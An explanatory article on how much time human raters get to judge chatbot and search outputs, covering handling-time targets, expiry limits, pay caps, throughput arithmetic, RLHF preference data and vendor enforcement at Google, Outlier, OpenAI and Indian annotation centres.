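# Seconds per judgment: how much time human raters get to judge AI outputs, and how much checking takes

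## What is a time budget for rating AI outputs?

Companies that build chatbots and search engines pay large numbers of people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. Raters often work at home, usually through a contractor and with a timer on the screen. A time budget is how long the company or contractor expects a rater to spend on one item, or the most time they allow. It can range from under a minute to several hours, depending on the task.

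Raters go by many job titles. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. The respondents included search quality raters, AI trainers, internet safety evaluators and "LLM evaluators" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). They mostly work for vendors, firms that supply human labour to AI developers, and they named 28 of these firms.

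### One task from start to finish

In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The chatbot writes two responses to this question (the prompt), each about 300 words long. Response A gives four days, while Response B gives one day and cites an official guideline.

The pair goes into a queue. At micro1, a vendor that has published a guide to its operations, a rater "claims" a task and the software then stops anyone else from claiming it. The rater reads the prompt and both responses, and perhaps rereads the project's instructions to see whether a cautious answer should beat a fuller one. To find out whether B's guideline exists, the rater has to search for it, open the page and find the passage about rice. A's four days have to be checked the same way. *I'm paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results* (Allen, 2024) gives an Oklahoma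 rater's account of this step. A search result appears, a timer runs, and the rater fact-checks AI-generated text by googling it, with a few minutes for the whole job.

Next the rater chooses between outputs A and B. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie, so the rater has to favour one output. On some projects the rater must also write a few sentences defending the choice before submitting it. At micro1, a reviewer may then reject the work and send it back to be redone.

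In a comparison, a rater judges which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. Checking the responses can be an explicit part of the task. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker in India whose job for Outlier, a platform for freelance AI work, was to "analyze, validate, and compare two answers".

### Where the judgments go

Preference data is a collection of comparisons that developers use to train or test a model. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model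 scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The middle step is where the rater's choice enters the mathematics. In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives response A a score r(A) and response B a score r(B), and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more probable. The basic form has no term for how a rater reached a choice, so a preference that took forty seconds counts as much as one that took forty minutes. Lambert notes that even answers on the eight-point scale are reduced to better or worse before training. The winning response only has to be preferred to the alternative on the screen, so both may be wrong.

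RLHF is no longer used alone. Lambert describes it as one part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on bulk text. Post-training also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark. AI models now supply much of the feedback people used to give, although the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

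Developers collect many comparisons only to measure which of two systems people prefer, using the same format as comparisons collected for training. For example, Kirn Gill II, a rater at the vendor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs one query through two versions of its search algorithm and has the rater rank the results side by side. A bad judgment in these comparisons makes the measurement less accurate, while one in preference data becomes part of what the model learns.

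### Several clocks on one task

A statement that raters "get five minutes" can refer to quite different things.

A time budget may be a target, such as the average estimated time (AET), which a client or vendor assigns to a task in advance and uses to judge a rater's speed and sometimes to determine the rater's pay. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet AETs. Average handling time (AHT) is a more ambiguous term. In *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, an FES blog post, the researcher Srravya Chandhiramowuli uses it for the time per item that client and vendor negotiate at the start of a project. But people also use it for the average time that raters actually take.

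*Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnography of two annotation centres in India, shows both senses of a time budget in one table. Staff there supported an automated shop checkout. Their work differed from rating chatbots but was managed with the same metrics. The agreed average handling time (AHT) for checking a customer's bill was 4.9 minutes, while the daily averages over one week in July 2022 ranged from 5.6 to 7.2 minutes. The researchers altered these values to protect the client, so they illustrate the two senses but should not be read as measurements.

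An expiry limit is how long a rater has to finish a task before the system withdraws it. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a task with a 300-second limit passed to another worker if it wasn't finished in that time, according to *HIT attributes*, Amazon's technical documentation for clients. Amazon advised clients to allow enough extra time for workers who ran into difficulties. The marketplace closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026).

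An expiry limit is poor evidence of how long a job takes, because it can be much longer than the work requires. In *Running Out of Time*, Yin, Suri and Gray (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to label product reviews of 150 to 200 words as positive or negative, which had taken less than 30 seconds on average in a pilot. All groups did the same work, but the limit was one minute, one hour or one day, depending on the group. Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, distinguishes expected time from the limit in its help page *Why does my submission show as timed-out?* The "intended completion time" is the researcher's estimate, and the "maximum time allowed" is a limit that Prolific derives from it. Participants who overrun the limit cannot submit, and researchers typically do not pay them.

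A cap on paid time, by contrast, lets raters keep working on a task past the limit but doesn't pay them for the extra time. Mercor, another vendor, recommends hourly pay to its clients and lists a "max paid time per task" as one way to discourage raters from lingering. It concedes that the cap also discourages them from taking on complex tasks that would take longer.

In practice, these categories overlap. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about reviewing YouTube videos, some possibly three hours long, with an estimated time of five minutes; ten minutes of work would earn five minutes of pay. If the worker understood the system correctly (the account begins "I think what is going on"), the AET also served as a pay cap. A former Outlier worker described projects where tasks expired after a one-hour maximum and the whole hour went unpaid, so the expiry limit also affected pay. Raters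 are also not always free to use the maximum time. Handshake AI's *Time tracking standards* requires them to stay within a "Maximum Handling Time" for each task, but lists consistently hitting that cap as an example of intentionally stretching the work, which it forbids.

### From minutes to judgments per hour

A throughput target is the number of judgments that someone wants per hour, day or week, from one rater or from a whole workforce. For one rater it is the time budget in another unit:

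judgments per hour = 3,600 / seconds per judgment.

At five minutes (300 seconds) per judgment, a rater makes 12 judgments an hour, or 96 in eight hours without breaks. An hourly quota can also be converted into a time per item. In *Making Data Work Count*, a team leader told annotators to finish at least 25 events an hour, which allows an average of at most 144 seconds each.

For a workforce, the time per task also depends on the number of workers. Some clients of the Indian centres paid for a fixed volume, and the researchers give 50,000 tasks a day as an example. If 1,000 people each work eight hours, they do 50 tasks each and have 9.6 minutes per task. With 500 people, they have 4.8 minutes. A client can therefore double its order without reducing the time per task if the vendor hires enough people.

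The formula assumes that raters always have work available, but they often don't. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. The time per judgment also depends on what counts as one judgment. In a long conversation, a rater may have to choose between responses at every turn, so a five-minute task with four turns leaves 75 seconds per comparison.

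Time on task is the time a rater actually spent, and it is hard to measure. Yin and colleagues logged when workers accepted, re-entered and submitted each task. They separated "queue time", which ends when the worker opens the task for the last time, from "dwell time", which runs from there to submission. Even dwell time can include a phone call or a second task in another tab. Self-reports are not a sure substitute for logs. *Characterizing Time Spent in Video Object Tracking Annotation Tasks* (Rechkemmer, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for 40 full-time annotators who were marking vehicles in video, and found that they differed significantly. It also found that 68% of the annotators spent part of their time consulting the guidelines, both before and during the task, so a timer that starts with the task misses the earlier reading.

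Back to the rice. Here is one way the numbers could fall for that single comparison, all of them invented.

| Quantity | Figure | What happens at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Target (AET or agreed AHT) | 5 minutes | The rater begins to count as slow |
| Throughput target | 4,000 comparisons a day from 50 raters, or 6 minutes each | The vendor falls behind on its order |
| Cap on paid time | 8 minutes | Pay stops |
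| Time on task | 11 minutes | The rater submits |
| Expiry limit | 60 minutes | The task passes to someone else |

This rater took more than twice the target time, worked three minutes without pay and finished well before the expiry limit. If everyone took 11 minutes, each rater would finish about 43 comparisons in eight hours, and the vendor would need about 92 raters to deliver 4,000. A journalist could report that raters on this project have five minutes, or that they have an hour, and cite a document for either figure.

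### The time that checking takes

Verification time is the time a competent person needs to establish whether an output is correct, and none of these clocks measures it. It depends heavily on the claim. One search may find B's guideline if it exists, but if it was made up, the rater has to look in enough places to be confident that there is nothing to find, which can take far longer.

Raters also need time for the rest of the job. Suppose the 11 minutes included two and a half for reading both responses, seven for checking the two claims, and one and a half for choosing a response and writing the justification. A rater who reads and writes at the same speed but keeps to the five-minute target has one minute left for checking. The rater can still submit the choice, and it will look like any other comparison in the data.

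Whether five minutes is too short depends on what the instructions require. If they ask only which response sounds friendlier, the rater doesn't need to consult the guideline, and five minutes may be more than enough. Allen, whose instructions included fact-checking, called the time allowed "less time than it takes to do the job right". More than half of the survey respondents with AETs felt that these were often too short for accurate work. However, the organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Feeling rushed also doesn't show how long the check would have taken. Finding out when the budget is too short requires comparing it, task by task, with the time the required check takes.

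## How many minutes do raters of commercial chatbots get?

Raters on Google projects have reported getting one to five minutes to compare or check chatbot answers. Workers at Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, report getting five minutes to two hours, and they usually get the longer times for bigger jobs than choosing between two answers. Most of these workers are generalists, whom vendors expect to handle any subject. Specialists can get several hours for one item.

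### Google's raters in 2023

In January 2023, Google began moving some of the people who rate its search results to rating chatbot answers. They had to compare two responses in a set time, which ranged from 60 seconds to several minutes. Some raters said they couldn't research the answers in that time, especially on technical subjects they didn't know, and ended up guessing. Thomas Maxwell reported this for Business Insider in April 2023, and Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarises his findings.

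One rater described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". The rater was complaining about how little time the task allowed for the work, so the three hours shouldn't be read as a measurement. The 60 seconds is more definite, but it is the low end of a range, and Search Engine Land doesn't report how many tasks had so little time. The tasks also didn't name Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, so raters had to infer which product they were working on.

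In February, Google also asked its own employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard, rewriting its answers or giving other feedback. That was a total per person, so we can't tell from it how long they spent on each answer.

In July, *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report that Fortune also carried, put the shortest deadlines for auditing an answer at three minutes. This figure is better evidence than a worker's memory because it came from documents that Bloomberg had seen. Six current Google contract workers also told Alba that their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex over the previous year. They had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise in them.

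Raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify, according to *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (Stackhouse, 2023), a September 2023 press release from the Alphabet Workers Union. At that rate, a rater could do 20 to 30 percent of the check before time ran out. The ten minutes is an estimate, but Stackhouse had been a rater for ten years. Stackhouse also said that the timing of AI tasks seemed random. If so, hard questions were no more likely than easy ones to get extra time.

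### What Google wanted checked

Under the Bard guidelines, raters had to judge how helpful a response was on six points, including specificity, coherence and how fresh the information was. They also had to make sure it contained nothing harmful, offensive or overly sexual, and nothing "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading". One rater at the vendor Appen compared two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care, rating them for helpfulness and relevance.

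But Google didn't expect raters to check answers thoroughly. They could look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and when they assessed helpfulness, Google told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In the example in its guidelines, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google treated this as a real but minor error, given the question.

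By that standard, three minutes is enough for some prompts. Alba describes one that asked for the best words to make from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w. The chatbot listed 43 words. The first was "wagon", which needs an n, and the other 42 were all "WOKE". A rater can give that answer a low score in a few seconds without looking anything up.

The instructions also covered harder cases, such as what evidence a rater could use to determine the right dosage of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A rater can quickly find many pages about lisinopril, but still has to find a reliable one and work out whether its dose fits the patient in the prompt.

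Raters who are told to overlook minor errors still have to find an error before they can decide that it is minor. A rater who stops after a quick search doesn't know whether the mistake they missed was a wrong film date or a wrong dose. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and a former Google AI ethicist, objected to the *Moonwalker* example, telling Alba that even small errors were troubling because they could make chatbots better at giving details that look correct but aren't.

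Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a Bard task that specified how much the rater had to check. The rater received a question, a response, a few AI-generated "target sentences" and the sources for them. Google warned that this material might misrepresent the source or add information that wasn't in it. The rater didn't have to search the web, but did have to read the sources and compare each sentence with its source. With three target sentences and three minutes, the rater would have at most a minute for each. Alba doesn't tie the three-minute deadline to a particular kind of task, so it may not have applied to this one.

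Google told Bloomberg that some workers who were concerned about accuracy may have been training the system for tone, presentation or other attributes instead. It also said that the ratings, which raters give on a sliding scale, don't directly affect its models' output, and that it has many other ways of improving accuracy.

The point about tone is plausible, because raters could easily have misunderstood a task's purpose. They had no direct contact with Google beyond a comment box, and they told Alba that they didn't know where their feedback went. But the explanation doesn't fit the tasks in which Google asked whether an answer contained verifiable evidence. The other ways of improving accuracy may limit the harm that a rushed rating does, but they don't give the rater more time. Google disputed one claim about speed, that an AI system automatically flagged workers who exceeded their time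 targets. Alba's article contains no denial of the three-minute deadlines.

### Five minutes to two hours

In 2024 Allen, the Oklahoma rater, was still getting only a few minutes to fact-check an AI-generated search result. A year later, a worker at Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes per task, all day, under "a strict handling time, which they closely monitor". Digitive is a subcontractor that supplies the vendor GlobalLogic with raters for Google projects.

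This worker described the job as fact-checking, so Google's 2023 explanation, that raters may have been judging tone, would not apply. It is less clear whether the five minutes was a strict limit or an average the worker had to maintain.

According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage generalist raters on its Gemini models to pass specialised answers to someone with more knowledge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This takes longer than passing the answer on, because raters have to read all of it and work out which claims they can judge. That uses up a good share of five minutes.

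A former Outlier worker said that tasks on some projects were supposed to take five minutes on average, but a single task could involve reading, grading and giving feedback on a text as long as an essay. An average is more forgiving than a limit on each task, because raters can use time saved on quick tasks for slow ones. For example, if one essay in a batch of ten tasks takes 20 minutes, the rater has 30 minutes for the other nine, or 3 minutes 20 seconds each. That is manageable if those nine are short, but not if several are essays.

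The same worker, whose tasks on some projects expired after an hour, had two hours on another project for adversarial probing, which means trying to provoke a model into failing. The worker had to continue with a single task until the model "broke". Those two hours were not time for judging an answer, and a worker might succeed in ten minutes or not at all, depending on how well the model resisted.

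Outlier's shorter and longer times may be closer than they look, because the longer one may cover several chats. Nieman Lab interviewed Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, for *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025). Partika reviewed real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT and rated the model's responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Partika worked mostly in 30-minute blocks, but the article doesn't give the number of chats in a block. One chat per block would mean Partika had six times the former Outlier worker's average of five minutes, while six chats would make the two times equal.

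In its interviews, raters described how they make the most of their limited time. Partika checked that a cover letter used the experience in the job description and struck the right tone, and that an analysis of Hamlet's soliloquy matched current thinking on the play. Partika also looked up anything involving science or mathematics. Many of the Outlier workers compared this to "spot checking" a news story, in which a journalist concentrates on figures, names and stated facts. This is a sensible way to use half an hour, but it can miss a faulty argument whose names and numbers are all correct.

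An hour can also be too short. For its 2025 investigation, AlgorithmWatch contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 in depth, mostly people who wrote prompts or evaluated responses. A language specialist in Western Europe said that Outlier's one-hour tasks were generally too hard to finish in an hour. Workers who needed longer could give up or continue at a lower pay rate, and some projects also limited the overtime. A teacher in the United States with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems, but could fix only one.

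In order of date, the reported times are:

| Source | Company | Task | Time | Kind of figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider, April 2023, via Search Engine Land | Google | Choose the better of two chatbot responses | 60 seconds to several minutes | Time allowed; unclear if a target or a hard limit | Raters' accounts, second-hand |
| Alba, July 2023 | Google (Bard) | Audit chatbot answers | As short as 3 minutes | Deadline, shortest case | Internal documents |
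| Stackhouse, September 2023 | Google (Bard) | Rate answers for quality and accuracy | Often 2 or 3 minutes | Time allowed | Named rater, union press release |
| Allen, 2024 | Google | Fact-check and rate AI-generated search results | A few minutes | Time allowed | Rater's own account |
| Nieman Lab, February 2025 | Outlier, on Meta AI and ChatGPT chats | Rate responses against a rubric | 30 minutes | Usual work block, number of chats unknown | Named rater |
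| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 | Google, via GlobalLogic and Digitive | Fact-checking | 5 minutes | Monitored handling time | One anonymous worker |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 | Outlier, client not named | Read, grade and comment on essay-length texts | 5 minutes | Target average | One anonymous former worker |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 | Outlier, client not named | Tasks on certain projects | 1 hour | Expiry limit | The same former worker |
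| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 | Outlier, client not named | Adversarial probing | 2 hours | Expiry limit | The same former worker |
| AlgorithmWatch, 2025 | Outlier, client not named | "One-hour tasks" in model training | 1 hour, then overtime at lower pay | Standard time | Anonymous workers in several countries |

### How typical are these times?

These accounts don't show how much time the average rater gets. Journalists and unions have good reason to report the tightest deadlines, since those best support the case that something is wrong. "As short as three minutes" would be true of a project where almost every task had a three-minute limit, but also of one where one task in twenty did and the rest had fifteen minutes.

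Half of the rows concern Google, probably in part because some of its raters belong to the Alphabet Workers Union, which published Stackhouse's statement and helped produce the 2025 interviews. The two reports from 2023 overlap because Stackhouse is also one of the workers in Alba's article, although Alba took the three-minute figure from documents. Google's large share of the rows is not evidence that its deadlines were shorter than other companies'.

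Most of the other workers are anonymous, which is understandable when vendors make them sign non-disclosure agreements. But without a name or project, nobody can tell whether two accounts describe the same work, or ask the vendor about a particular deadline.

Vendors and workers may give different numbers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023, in TIME) describes workers at the vendor Sama who labelled disturbing text to make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers said they went through 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama said it expected about 70 a shift, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*. In an eight-hour shift, the workers' count would leave roughly two to three minutes per passage and Sama's nearly seven. The workers also said they stayed well past their assigned hours, which would close some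 of the gap. Flagging toxic text is a different job from rating answers, but the dispute is a reason to be cautious about any time budget that only one side has described.

The best-supported claim is that in 2023 Google set deadlines of about three minutes for at least some judgments of chatbot answers. The figure of five minutes for fact-checking in 2025 comes from one person's account. That account is believable because it closely matches what Allen and Stackhouse described, but it can't show how much time Google's raters get in general.

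### OpenAI, xAI and work outside the United States

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors judge ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, had seen instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. Sometimes a summary of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT appears above the prompt. The contractor then writes down what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of responses.

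Contractors can therefore use much of their time before they start rating. If a contractor had the same five minutes as the Digitive worker, and spent a minute and a half reading the conversation and half a minute summarising it, three minutes would remain for the responses. Four responses would get 45 seconds each, including the written critique. The five minutes is only for illustration, and OpenAI may allow far more.

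Project Lily also requires less fact-checking than the Google work of 2025. OpenAI's guide describes an excellent response as "helpful and accurate", but Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on Cox's reporting, reports that contractors don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. They check whether ChatGPT answers the prompt and look for faults such as flattery, condescension and claims to human experience. A generalist can judge most of those faults from the text alone, so a short time limit might be enough. One reviewer, paid more than $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and said the rules kept changing and often contradicted one another.

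Accounts from outside the United States often describe the work without timing it. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes an interview with Khaleda Khan, who spent six months in Canada training Grok, xAI's chatbot. Much of Khan's job was tracing how Grok had reached an answer and correcting invented facts, especially about politics, crime and breaking news. That could take far longer than picking the better of two answers, but Khan gives no time per answer. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India, did annotation and language work for the vendor Invisible Technologies and earned more by completing more tasks, which gives a worker a reason to hurry even without a timer. The Outlier worker in India who compared pairs of answers told AlgorithmWatch they worked about five hours a day for around three days. The total was about 15 hours, but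 the time per pair is unknown because the number of pairs isn't given.

Working fast can also get a rater into trouble. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people, for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The projects forbid using AI, and contractors who review others' work look for signs of it, including very fast completion. Reviewers are instructed to go by the overall pattern, not a single clue. A fast submission may only mean that the item was as easy as the 42 repetitions of "WOKE", or it may mean that the rater never tried. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox of sometimes choosing responses at random or picking the worst one on purpose.

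## How do vendors set and enforce the pace?

At the two Indian centres in *Making Data Work Count*, the client and the vendor agreed on how long a rater's timer should run, and the client had more bargaining power. Vendors enforce the agreed pace mainly by controlling raters' pay and their access to more work.

### Agreeing on a handling time

When a client sent the Indian centres a new kind of task, staff began with what they called benchmarking. They worked on the dataset for about an hour and averaged the number of tasks each person finished. The vendor proposed that average to the client as a target, and production started only after the client approved it.

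Clients often asked for more tasks per hour. One manager described a client who said the team had done 100 tasks an hour on earlier sets and might do better now that the task had changed a little. On a mapping project, benchmarking gave 50 tasks an hour, but the client had worked through some samples of its own and wanted 60 to 70. That would cut the time per task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60.

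While team leaders were arguing for lower targets, senior managers at the same centres were asking the same clients for more work, which gave the vendor a reason to give way. One centre had five people on a client's first project in 2012 and more than 1,500 working for that client ten years later. Chandhiramowuli writes in the FES post that vendors try to resist unrealistic demands "without jeopardising the client relationship".

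Even a target that the client accepts without argument is likely to be optimistic, because an hour's trial doesn't show how tired people get. A senior manager at the vendor's headquarters complained that clients don't acknowledge this, saying that someone who repeats the same task all day "cannot keep delivering the same count".

Benchmarking also suits some tasks much better than others. A senior manager in India told Chandhiramowuli that six seconds was the "industry standard" for drawing a box around an object in a picture. At that speed, one person draws 600 boxes in a one-hour trial. Nearly everything the worker needs is in the picture, so the times shouldn't vary much. If their standard deviation is six seconds, the trial's average has a standard error of only about a quarter of a second.

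When raters compare chatbot answers, a question about drug doses may take ten times as long as a request for a joke. At an average of five minutes each, one person finishes 12 comparisons in an hour. If the standard deviation is also five minutes, the average of those 12 has a standard error of about 1.4 minutes. Ten people working for an hour would reduce the standard error to less than half a minute, but the drug question would still take far longer than the average.

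When a vendor uses the average time as a cap, raters can lose pay on tasks that take longer. Handshake tells its raters that time caps come from an analysis of similar tasks and "reflect the average time needed to complete them". Suppose eight tasks in a batch take four minutes each and two take 20, for an average of 7.2 minutes. If every task is capped at 7.2 minutes, a rater who does all ten properly works for 72 minutes and gets paid for about 46. Handshake could avoid the problem by analysing easy and hard tasks separately, if it can tell in advance which are which.

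Vendors that charge by the task build the time budget into the price. According to Mercor, such a vendor has to estimate how long the task will take and how many people will review it, then add a margin. Preparing the quote can take several weeks and a pilot. Mercor says the instructions are almost certain to change within a month, and the vendor then has to reprice the task. If it doesn't, and the new instructions add a step, raters do more work for the same money.

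### What a throughput target leaves open

Some clients care less about the time per task than about how many judgments they get in a day. In 2019, OpenAI was fine-tuning an early language model, GPT-2, in a loop. The model wrote samples, raters judged them, and OpenAI retrained the model on those judgments before it wrote more, so delays in rating would hold up the whole process. According to a summary of *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, a November 2019 blog post by the vendor Scale AI, OpenAI required about 5,000 labels an hour, each returned in under 30 minutes. The summary also says that Scale AI's system made about a million labels a week possible.

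An hour divided by 5,000 is 0.72 seconds, but the labels came from many people working at once:

raters working at once = judgments per hour × minutes per judgment / 60.

Producing 5,000 judgments an hour takes about 83 raters if each judgment takes one minute, 417 if it takes five, and 2,500 if it takes thirty. The hourly figure alone therefore doesn't show whether anyone was rushed.

The 30-minute requirement rules out the last case, because a judgment that took half an hour would leave no time to wait for a free rater. A five-minute judgment would leave up to 25 minutes for waiting. The requirement therefore sets a high upper limit on the time per judgment, and judgments could have taken any amount of time below it.

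The weekly figure is best read as a round number for capacity, since 5,000 labels an hour, day and night, comes to 840,000 a week. OpenAI's project also needed far fewer than a million. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), teaching the model to summarise took 60,000 labels, and simpler tasks took 5,000 each. At Scale AI's stated hourly rate, that is twelve hours of labelling for summaries and one hour for a simpler task.

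Meta collected far more for Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023. Its raters wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses and marked how much better it was. They produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. If each comparison took five minutes, the total would be about 118,000 hours.

The five-minute figure is an assumption, used to give a sense of how many people Meta would have needed as the batches grew. The lengths below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and each covers a conversation plus one of the two responses.

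| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average length | Hours at 5 minutes each | Raters at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5,561 | 547 tokens | 463 | 12 |
| 7th | 84,388 | 662 tokens | 7,032 | 176 |
| 14th | 249,356 | 1,008 tokens | 20,780 | 519 |

At one minute per comparison, the last batch would need about 104 full-time raters, and at ten minutes about 1,040. Even the larger number could be right, since one Indian centre had 1,500 people working for a single client. Meta took on more raters as the project went on and found that they became more efficient with practice.

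The work also got harder. Raters had 84% more text to read per example in the last batch than in the first, and because the models had improved, the two responses were more often close in quality. If Meta had kept the time per comparison constant, raters would have had to read faster or check less.

Raters come under pressure when an order grows faster than the workforce. Between the 13th and 14th batches, the number of comparisons rose by 18%, from 210,881 to 249,356. With the same raters working the same hours, five minutes per comparison would have fallen to about four and a quarter.

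### What happens to slow raters

The most direct penalty is not paying for time beyond the limit. One Telus worker described getting five minutes' pay for ten minutes' work. If that account is right and the worker was on $14 an hour, as some Telus raters are, the effective rate was $7 an hour. Handshake has a similar written rule that time beyond the cap is unpaid, but the rater still has to submit the task and resubmit it if a reviewer asks for revisions. Handshake lets raters pause the timer for breaks and correct the recorded time before they submit.

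A time limit after which a task expires unpaid is much harsher than a cap on paid time. With a one-hour cap, a rater who takes 61 minutes loses one minute's pay. On the Outlier projects where tasks expired unpaid after an hour, the same rater lost pay for the whole task. A rater who is still checking facts after 55 minutes therefore has a strong reason to stop and submit the task as it is. On the adversarial probing project, even raters who worked quickly could go unpaid, because someone who failed to break the model in two hours earned nothing, the former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

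Vendors also threaten slow raters with the loss of future work. A Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of rating projects for Google told staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". He explained that "we don't have this project yet", which suggests that the vendor was still competing for the contract. If so, raters were working faster partly to help their employer win it. Another Digitive worker called the AET "the almighty driver", especially after layoffs. Workers couldn't see whether they were ahead of or behind their colleagues, so some pushed themselves until they burned out.

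In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those weren't paid during the suspension. It's unclear how many of these suspensions were related to speed. Vendors often use automated systems to flag workers who miss their metrics, but the metrics cover quality as well as time. Workers themselves may not know, since only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to remain in good standing.

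At the Indian centres, people did much of the monitoring, using spreadsheets. Workers entered their counts every hour, and the team leader who wanted 25 events an hour told them they could leave for lunch only if they had met that target. Team leaders also used the counts to anticipate mistakes. On a project with a target of 250 product matches a day, one explained that a person who had done only 30 or 40 in the morning would rush in the afternoon and make more errors. Managers later rated each worker from 1 to 4 based on speed, accuracy and a "goodwill" score, which covered behaviour such as helping colleagues and not taking unplanned leave.

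Vendors can monitor raters more closely with software, but it may measure the wrong thing. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes working for an AI training company that required workers to run a tracking program on their own laptops. The program counted mouse movement as work. Anyone whose productivity score fell below 65% risked being put on a list of people with restricted access to tasks. Salomons learned to move the mouse slowly around the desk while reading, and eventually stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching video.

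The same company also timed each task, and Salomons writes that its tools would "time out and give the work to someone else" when a worker went over the expected time. This is one person's account of an unnamed company. Most of the work was matching images and writing prompts, with some reviews of AI output. A score that depends on mouse use would be especially bad for comparing long answers, because a careful rater spends most of the time reading and hardly touches the mouse.

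*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, describes systems that track data workers' keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. It covers data workers in general, so it doesn't show how often vendors track chatbot raters this way. In 2024, Accenture contractors who worked on Google Help won a union contract that bans keystroke and mouse monitoring.

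Responsibility for enforcement is often disputed. Google denied that an AI system flagged slow raters, and told Alba that the vendor Appen handled all performance reviews and that suppliers decide workers' hours and tasks. Appen didn't respond to Alba's questions. Google's denial therefore doesn't settle whether Appen had its own system, and a rater who received a warning would have had trouble telling which company's system it came from.

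### Skipping tasks that take too long

A rater who can't finish a task in the time allowed can sometimes skip it or escalate it to someone more senior. The best figures on this come from the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. The organisers first tested their questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union. They also interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents for about an hour each, choosing volunteers from a range of jobs and companies.

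About 110 respondents had AETs, so the majority who found them too short was at least 56 people. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. It isn't clear whether these percentages refer to all respondents or only to those with AETs.

These are small numbers from a self-selected group. The figures on skipping are still useful because they describe specific behavior, such as skipping a task every week for lack of time. The complaint about accuracy is an opinion, and someone who dislikes the job might call any target too short. Respondents could still misremember how often they skipped tasks, or blame the AET when they skipped tasks they found unpleasant.

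Skipping long tasks protects the rater, but it could lead vendors to set shorter time limits later. In the earlier example of ten tasks, eight need four minutes each and two need 20. If raters complete all ten, the average is 7.2 minutes. If they skip the two long ones, the average falls to four minutes, and a vendor who looks only at completed tasks may conclude that raters need less time. Raters who hurry to stay ahead of their colleagues would also lower the average. None of the vendors has described cutting a target for this reason, but any vendor that sets limits from past averages runs this risk.

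Until late 2024, Google's instructions for rating Gemini told raters at GlobalLogic to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new instructions, which TechCrunch reported that December, told them to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and to add a note if they lacked the expertise. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) gives both versions.

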